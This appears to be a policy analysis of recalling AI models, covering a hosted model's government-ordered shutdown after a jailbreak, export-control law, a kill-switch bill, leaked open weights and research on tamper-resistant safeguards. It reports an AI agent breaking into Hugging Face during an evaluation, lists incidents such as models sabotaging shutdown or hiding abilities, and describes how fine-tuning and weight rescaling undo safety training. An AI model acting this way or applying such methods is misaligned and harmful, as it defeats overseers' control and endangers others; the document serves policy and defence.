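Control of the servers also made a repair possible. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Unlike Microsoft's patch for EternalBlue, the classifier did not depend on owners installing it, so it covered every Fable user on the day the model returned. However, it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

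### What the shutdown could not undo

Customers kept everything the models had produced between 9 and 12 June, including any code, analysis or lists of software flaws. Anthropic had required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, so it could check what users had obtained, which a publisher of weights cannot do. But it could not take the output back. A rival could also have used the answers for distillation, although three days is a short time for that.

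The people who knew the jailbreak still knew it. The new classifier should have made the jailbreak nearly useless against Fable, but it doesn't protect other companies' models.

The weights also remained on Anthropic's servers, or the company could not have restored the service. Switching off a hosted model is therefore more like locking a warhead in a guarded vault than dismantling it, because customers can no longer use the model but someone could still steal it.

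Finally, comparable tools remained available elsewhere. The Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter about GPT-5.5, but it had no such power over a Chinese developer.

### What the shutdown cost

The shutdown took a tool away from defenders as well as attackers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown reduced the cyber capabilities of American allies. Anthropic's partners, who had been using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers did, lost access to it for two weeks.

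Customers also learned that they could lose an American model without notice. On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model and promoted it as a model that companies could install on their own machines. The next day the city government of Rio de Janeiro released an open model based on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese laboratory Sakana AI advertised its new model as free of export-control risk.

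Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that these releases were no coincidence. They are probably right about the advertising. But large models take a long time to train, so Z.ai must already have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready, and the order can have affected only when and how it was released. Chinese open-weight models were also gaining users long before June. Their share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

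Investors seem to have expected Chinese developers to benefit. In an August letter to the administration, five senators wrote that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory had roughly doubled after the suspension, and warned that unpredictable restrictions would push companies and governments towards Chinese models (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kahn (2026) described panic in Europe about depending on American AI, and delight among China's open-source developers. None of this measures how many customers switched. If many did, the order will have moved them to models that a government cannot switch off.

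The order did not apply to citizens or permanent residents, so it excluded fewer engineers than Graylin and Rosenwasser claim. They say that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the engineers at American laboratories because up to 70% of the technical staff are foreign-born, but many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Rozenshtein says, more carefully, that the order could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

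Two weeks later, the government took a less disruptive approach with OpenAI, which agreed to its request to initially limit the new GPT-5.6 to selected partners. The public did not yet have access to GPT-5.6, so no customer lost a model they were already using.

### GPT-4o: easy to remove, hard to keep away

A provider can also have trouble withdrawing a model when no government is involved. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, its popular older model, from the ChatGPT menu. The removal was technically easy, but many users objected strongly. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmer manner or treated it as a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers.

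This case shows that a provider's control over its servers is only useful if the provider is willing to risk losing subscribers, who can cancel and in 2025 had plenty of other models to choose from. But OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o as an emergency safety measure, so we can't conclude that the company would have given in to users if the model had been dangerous.

OpenAI waited until February 2026 to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. By then, it said, only about 0.1% of users were choosing the model on a given day. People still protested, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Giving people six months to get used to the alternatives seems to have worked better than removing the model overnight, though a government that fears an imminent attack can't wait that long.

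The two withdrawals suggest that a hosted model becomes harder to recall as people come to depend on it. Fable had been available for only three days, and Anthropic could tell users that the company had no choice.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick relied on export control law, which normally applies to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. His order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

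The letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the department had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. The military intelligence rule is an odd basis for cutting off civilians in countries such as Canada.

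It is also doubtful that Anthropic exported anything. A Canadian who asks Fable a question receives an answer, while the model stays on a server. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the department lacked that power.

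Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes an argument the government could make, that access to a model amounts to a transfer because users can extract its abilities through distillation. Its reason is that the rules distinguish between revealing a technology and merely making it possible for someone to work it out. For example, giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct its source code.

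Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The rules cover information that people need to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for a cyberattack. An answer containing such instructions could then be an export even if access to the model is not. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, without identifying any dangerous kind of answer. To justify such a broad restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep dangerous answers from foreign users, which was the point in dispute.

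The law is clearest about the weights, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. A control on weights would affect foreign employees who work with them directly, but not ordinary customers.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June about his evidence and legal authority. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also asked whether he had skipped a legally required review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a hearing in July that no such review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

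Legion LegalTech, an American company that had been using Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for a court to rule on them. The government therefore has not had to prove that it had the authority to order the shutdown, and companies still don't know whether it could order another.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

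Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the House letter, introduced a bill on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after a serious incident.

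The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Serious incidents include a system sabotaging an order to shut it down, hiding its abilities from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

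A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during the review, and if the department didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown would be reversible.

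Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A system that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company as big as Anthropic could bear that fine more easily, but it would still come to more than $7 billion over a year.

Supporters say that no current law guarantees that a company can shut down its most powerful models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An opinion piece in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, argues that a compulsory switch would give attackers a new weakness to exploit. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a built-in way to read messages. Researchers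 soon found a serious flaw in the chip. This objection is weaker for hosted models, because their providers can already turn off their servers, as Anthropic did. The article also warns that foreign governments will not want to rely on AI that Washington can disable, which is more persuasive after the reaction in June.

The bill also has an awkward exemption for testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agent did this during an internal evaluation, using a model that OpenAI had not released.

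The bill would not have authorised the June order either, because a flaw that researchers report before anyone exploits it does not meet the bill's definition of an incident. Read strictly, the revenue test would also exempt a new model like Fable, which had earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security could close that gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

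The bill would do little about models people have already downloaded, because it applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. A competing bipartisan bill on AI audits and incident reporting, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced limit what states can require of developers. Lieu says he would reject any bill that stops states from setting stricter rules than the federal government's.

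## Published model weights, from LLaMA to Kimi K3

A company that has published a model's weights cannot stop others from using them by switching off a server. It can delete the file from its own page and ask other sites to delete their copies. In 2023 Meta asked other sites to remove material linked to a leaked model, and in 2024 Runway, an AI company in New York, deleted a published model from its own page. People could still get both models afterwards.

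### LLaMA and Stable Diffusion

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody on the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to a copy of the weights. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server, so anyone who downloaded the weights could also supply them to others.

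Meta responded with takedown notices, which ask a website to remove material on copyright grounds. In response to one, GitHub, a site for sharing code, removed a small program that downloaded the LLaMA weights. The program contained no weights, and removing it did not affect the copies on BitTorrent. The notices' legal basis was uncertain because courts had not decided whether copyright covers weights, which are produced by a training algorithm rather than written by a person.

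In the same weeks, other people made the model more useful. One programmer published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop, and a Stanford team announced that it had fine-tuned one of them to follow instructions for less than $600. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, so the company had little reason to pursue copies of the first.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes pictures from written descriptions. Runway put the model's weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in October 2022. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in the collection of web images from which developers had drawn the model's training data. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway deleted the model's page in August 2024 without explaining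 why.

The deletion broke programs that fetched the model from Runway's address, until their developers pointed them to another address. Copies were easy to find, including one that other users uploaded to Hugging Face itself. The model is only a few gigabytes and runs on a gaming computer, and people had already built many other image models on it.

Neither case seriously tested what a recall could achieve. Meta tried to get some of the links to its model taken down. Runway removed one page and, as far as outsiders know, asked nobody else to do anything. Hugging Face left up copies it could have deleted. A determined effort by the publisher and the large hosting sites might at least have kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 from many casual users.

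### Kimi K3: tested before the release

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July, the deadline it had promised to meet. At 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), it was the largest open-weight model yet released, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that three independent rankings placed it first, second and third among all models, although Moonshot said it still trailed the best closed ones.

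During those eleven days, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the hosted model could carry out cyberattacks. They published their results, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before Moonshot released the weights.

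ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model gets from triggering a flaw towards running its own code on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyberattacks, scored 24%. The leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They reached the last and most dangerous stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while K3 never reached it.

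The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven.

K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do, and the public versions of the American models would help an attacker less. The simulated network was also an easy target, with a deliberate route for the attacker, no active defenders, and no consequences for setting off alarms.

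One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Someone who holds the weights can keep trying without a provider noticing. If the true rate is 10%, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). An attacker's odds would be worse against a real company, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Collingridge complained that the need for control becomes plain only when change has become difficult. In this case both governments had a warning while the weights were still on Moonshot's servers, but neither had authority over a Chinese company. The warning was also not alarming enough to be decisive, because K3 was well behind models already on the market, though those models had providers who could monitor them.

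### How far behind are open models?

The gap between closed and open models also affects how much a government gains by switching off a hosted model, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June. The capability stays scarce only until an open-weight model can do the same things.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on the 32-step network attack it later used to test K3, with ten runs per model.

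| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | network attack | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The last row shows a longer lag than the headline "four to seven months", because Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not among the best models at cyberattacks even then. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from only a few simulated networks.

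The estimate covers only cyberattacks, and it may slightly understate the open models' abilities because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them. The closed models in the comparison date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI warns that open models may not match those jumps as quickly.

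K3 offers a rough update on the gap. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network attack, in April, and K3 completed it about three months later, in July. This comparison is generous to K3 because it counts K3's single success and ignores its much lower average.

If a gap of four to seven months applied to Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, an open-weight model with the same cyber abilities would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. Even a permanent shutdown of Fable would then have delayed access to those abilities by only about half a year. That delay can still be useful. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards.

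### What a ban could reach

In the week before Moonshot released the weights, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the company of training on the outputs of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government's options included sanctions and the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods and technology. Uren also cites a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies ask for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

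Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, Lawfare reported. In the letter, published by Microsoft (2026), they argue that open-weight models widen access, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. The signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents them out. The closed laboratories have an equally strong interest in a ban, because a free model of similar quality undercuts their prices.

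Uren opposes an outright ban and gives an example from that same month. After an AI agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. The models' safeguards interfered because the analysis involved real attack commands and the providers could not tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no sensitive data had to leave the company, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

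The measures under discussion would have different effects. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to get American chips for its next model, but would not stop an American from downloading K3. Treasury sanctions could forbid dealings with the company, but a free download involves very little dealing. American law also exempts informational materials from many sanctions, so a court might have to decide whether model weights qualify as such.

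Making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which Lawfare also mentions, would have a more direct effect. Hugging Face, the large cloud providers and NVIDIA, which lists K3 in its own catalogue, all have American offices and lawyers, so most would probably remove the model quickly. A bank or hospital would also stop using it if an auditor might find it. Moonshot released K3 under its own licence, according to TechInformed, and a licence, like liability, works on businesses that somebody can find and sue.

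A ban would have much less effect on copies that people had already stored. The weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so they fit on a two-terabyte drive, and copying them over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over three hours. Chinese hosting sites would still offer the file, and Americans could download it from those sites or from each other. Hosts that wanted to comply could recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint.

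A ban would therefore be fairly effective at taking K3 away from law-abiding American companies, including those that use it for defence, but attackers could keep it. It would recall the model from the wrong people, like a gun buyback that collects mostly from low-risk owners.

The better argument for a ban is that it could discourage developers from publishing future models. A product director at Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, said in November 2025 that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". If developers publish to reach foreign customers, closing a large market gives them less reason to publish. But American customers are only part of the market, and Chinese developers also publish to contribute to research.

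Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For a model as large as K3, computing hardware is the obvious candidate.

### Does the hardware keep some control in place?

K3 is too large to run on an ordinary laptop. Moonshot stores each of K3's 2.8 trillion weights in about half a byte, or 1.4 terabytes in total, and a computer needs fast access to nearly all of them. Nvidia lists its Blackwell data-centre chips as the supported hardware. One common Blackwell chip has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so eight would hold the weights with almost no room for anything else. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

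The hardware needed to run the model is a real barrier for a teenager at home, but a small one for a government, a company or a well-funded criminal group, because they can rent the chips. If someone needs 16 chips and pays $5 an hour for each, running the model costs $80 an hour, which is less than many companies pay a security consultant.

K3's design also makes it easier to run than its size suggests. According to a copy of its documentation on Hugging Face, the model contains 896 "experts", or specialised parts, and uses only 16 of them, plus two shared ones, for each fragment of text. The others have to be available because they may be used for the next fragment, but someone willing to wait longer for answers could keep most of the weights in cheaper, slower memory.

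People who don't want to run a model themselves can pay a hosting company for each use. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 with either of the Claude Opus models. But a hosting company can monitor its customers and cut them off. To avoid that, they have to buy their own machines or rent them from someone who does not ask what they run.

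So the need for this hardware gives some control to cloud companies and the governments that regulate them. To use that control, a cloud company would have to know its customers and detect forbidden models on rented machines, which is difficult if the customer encrypts or modifies the weights. The control also weakens as chips get cheaper. Hardware stopped being a barrier to running the smaller versions of LLaMA within days of the leak, after a programmer compressed the weights to about four bits per number. K3's developers have already compressed its weights in this way, so further compression would reduce its hardware needs by less.

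K3 is expensive to run, but that doesn't reduce the number of stored copies. Anyone who has the file can keep it on a drive for about a hundred dollars and wait until they can afford to run it. K3 will become easier to run every year, unlike Iran's F-14s, which became harder to fly as their parts wore out.

### European and American rules on release

The European Union's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to enforce these rules was due to begin in August 2026.

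It is unclear what a recall would mean for a file that people have downloaded. The Act defines the recall of an AI *system* as a measure that aims to get it returned to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A publisher cannot do any of these things to a file on someone else's computer. It could take down its own page, ask hosting sites to delete their copies and tell known users to stop using the file. Because the definition covers measures that aim at these results, a publisher that did all this might satisfy the law even if thousands of copies survived.

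The Act also defines withdrawal, which means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. This suits published weights better because it calls for closing supply channels without having to collect copies. European companies that had built products on the model might have to replace it. A developer outside Europe with no assets there could ignore the fine but would risk losing European business.

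American export controls mostly exempt published technology, though they require a licence to post files for printing guns online. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models, but it excluded published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule a few months later. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary review of new models, which reportedly also excludes open-weight models.

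Such exclusions make sense for weights that are already public, because a licence to export something has little point once everyone has it. But exempting open-weight models from review before release leaves out the models for which review is most valuable, because their developers cannot withdraw them afterwards. Tech Policy Press agrees with the industry letter that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but wants their developers to be required to reduce risks to an acceptable level.

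American law may limit any stronger rule. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. In February, the Third Circuit left a similar question open in a ruling on computer files for making guns. If courts treat weights as purely functional code, the government will be able to regulate them much more freely.

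### China's draft export controls

The developers of the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so Beijing could do more about future releases than Washington or Brussels. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and the public had until 15 November to comment. In the meantime, companies had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies.

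The thresholds are in an annex. According to Rong (2026), in *No Getting Away: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, the core technology of a large model needs a licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) also gives the figure of 2 trillion parameters. K3 is over that limit, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is under it but ranks in the top ten. A model can stop meeting the ranking condition because its competitors improve, without becoming any less dangerous.

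These thresholds have little effect on published models. The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or academic papers, so K3 and V4-Pro are exempt in practice. Future open releases would get an automatic licence. The ministry told state media that such exports could go ahead almost as soon as a company files the paperwork (Xie and Huang, 2026, *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revised Export Catalogue*).

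The ministry also said that giving foreigners access to a hosted model does not count as exporting it. Lutnick took the opposite position, which is legally doubtful, when he restricted Fable 5 in June.

The draft's treatment of published weights is harder to understand as a safety measure. A Chinese company that wants to install an unpublished, restricted model on a foreign customer's machines needs a licence, which the ministry might refuse. If the company publishes the same weights worldwide, the licence is automatic. Yet the private customer is one known holder under contract, so the company has at least some chance of getting the model back.

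One explanation is that Beijing is protecting ownership as well as safety. Rong links the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. Open release does not give a foreign owner control of a Chinese company, and it helps Chinese models win users abroad.

The ministry also gives safety reasons. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, which the ministry says could be used to attack critical infrastructure. It would also restrict technology that uses AI to find software flaws. General models like K3 can do some of this work, and it is unclear at what point they would fall under those entries.

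So far the registration requirement does not seem to have stopped anyone. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), a commentary that defends the policy, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered and went ahead with open releases and foreign licensing within a week of the announcement. CNAS, a Washington think tank, still called the draft a potential shift in Beijing's longtime position in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* Even an automatic licence requires a company to tell the ministry before it publishes. If Beijing later decides that a model is too dangerous to release, it will already have a procedure for learning about the model before its weights are distributed.

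## Locks built into model weights

Some researchers want developers to publish model weights that anyone could download and run but that would not help with a weapon or a cyberattack. This requires a lock that works without a supplier to enforce it, even though the person holding the file can change any number in it.

### Why ordinary safeguards come off

Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters and monitoring that a hosting provider would add. Removing the model's trained refusals takes a little more work, but they can do it by retraining the model with the same techniques the developer used.

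Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves what it knows in place. Unlearning methods try to make a finished model forget, but they tend to have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues cite research that reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safeguards, so someone who has the weights can weaken those safeguards by accident.

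In May 2026 the Financial Times and the safety group Alice reported that altered versions of Meta and Google models answered dangerous questions, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Google replied that the problem is known and affects all open models, and that it tests its own models before launch.

### Training against a simulated attacker

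*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method meant to make model weights resist retraining. The developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to restore a dangerous ability, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack makes less progress. The developer also trains the model to keep its ordinary abilities. After many rounds, the dangerous ability should be hard to restore by fine-tuning.

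The paper reported that TAR was the first method to withstand every attack in its tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two later groups found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. It adds that attackers could consistently undo the tamper-resistance methods of the time within several hundred training steps. One likely reason is that a developer can train only against the attacks it thinks of, while an attacker can choose a method after seeing the trained model.

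*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes preparing a model before release so that it resists learning abilities it does not yet have.

### How much retraining does it take?

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how much training it takes to restore the ability. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery time as the number of updates until the model's error on the dangerous task falls to a chosen level. An update is one small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

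Suppose the error starts at 0.8, the attacker wants to reduce it to 0.1, and each update removes 2% of the remaining error. The attack takes 103 updates, because 0.8 × 0.98^103 is just under 0.1. If the attacker finds a method that removes 10% per update, it takes 20. The published model is the same in both cases, so the recovery time depends on the attack as well as the model. To promise that a lock will hold, a developer needs to know the recovery time under the fastest attack anyone will find, but tests can only measure it for attacks that someone has already tried.

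### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR is meant to lock an ability that is still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent the model from learning the ability at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text related to biological weapons from the training data.

The filter was based on a list of terms from relevant biology papers. The stronger version discarded every document containing two or more of these terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small AI model in the final stage to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. This combined filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

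The test used multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is not very dangerous in itself. The filtered models did about as well as chance on a version that kept them from comparing the possible answers. They showed no measurable loss in unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of papers they had removed. The models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), more than ten times what the best methods for protecting a finished model could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of the methods for protecting finished models.

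The researchers acknowledge that this is still a small amount of training. The full attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $170 at $5 an hour per chip. Good training data may be a bigger obstacle. The questions and papers used in these tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and really dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

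Filtering also doesn't stop someone who has the model from supplying the missing knowledge. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. Someone who can find the right passage may need the model less, but the model can still explain the passage and apply it. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics, made it harder to get answers this way. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents.

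The method suits rare facts better than general skills. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding abilities are useful for both legitimate work and cyberattacks. A filter that removed everything useful to a hacker would probably leave the model poor at programming. The experiment also used a much smaller model than today's leading ones. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters.

### Does missing knowledge slow an attacker down?

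Rosati and colleagues dispute what the *Deep Ignorance* experiment showed. They consider the measured resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning that the results come from the particular numbers that represent the model and not from what the model lacks.

Suppose part of a model multiplies two weights, *a* and *b*, and only their product affects the answers. Setting both to 1 gives the same product as setting *a* to 10 and *b* to 0.1, so the model behaves identically. But training adjusts the two weights separately. In the second version, the training signal for *b* is ten times as strong, and each change in *b* has ten times the effect on the product, so learning through *b* is initially 100 times as fast. Large language models contain many such pairs, and anyone who has the model file can rescale them with little compute and no additional training data.

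The researchers tested this by fine-tuning the original filtered and unfiltered models separately on 1,173 of the biology questions for 293 updates. They held back another 100 questions for testing and repeated each run three times with the questions in a different order.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final score on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
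| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 42.7% |

The rescaled filtered model reached 60% as quickly as the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model looked more resistant than the filtered one even though it had been trained on the full data, so slow recovery does not prove that knowledge is missing.

They also show that missing knowledge does not guarantee slow recovery. For example, suppose the correct answer is *x*, which is always 1 or −1, and a model answers *a* times *x*. If *a* is 0, the model always answers 0, which gives no information about the correct answer, yet a single update can set *a* to 1 and make every answer right.

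The mathematical point is sound, but the experiment does not show that filtering is useless. The researchers sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, so they did not compare each at its fastest. On unseen questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one, though the gap could be due to chance, given so few questions and runs. They also trained on a few hundred batches of questions, while O'Brien and colleagues used thousands of batches of scientific text. The *Deep Ignorance* results may hold up better under that kind of attack.

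The two groups disagree less than the strongest statements suggest. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can be useful but object to treating it as a guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues had already warned that other attacks would probably work better than the ones they used.

### Withholding part of the model

Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could instead collect the risky abilities in a separate part of the model, keep that part for approved users and publish the rest.

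Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues add small modules to a model before training it (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). Text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in that module. Deleting the module removes most of the model's ability in virology. They tried this with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. One training run gave roughly the same results as training five separate models on filtered data.

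They tested models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models lost more of the removed abilities, which is encouraging. However, their simulated attacker fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover part of what was removed.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start with a finished model that, like Kimi K3, is made up of many "experts". They add new experts and let only those learn from dangerous text. They train the original experts only on general text, so that the dangerous knowledge in them fades. The developer removes the new experts before publishing the model.

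This lowered the model Qwen3.5's score on biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give about 25%. Further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary data raised the score to 42.8%. With the best of the other methods tested, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would resist an attacker, because the further training was not designed to restore dangerous knowledge. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer also puts the removed experts back for this training and cuts them out again afterwards. Dangerous knowledge that would otherwise be stored in the rest of the model can then be stored in those experts and removed with them. Someone who downloaded the model would not have those experts and would have no reason to cut anything out.

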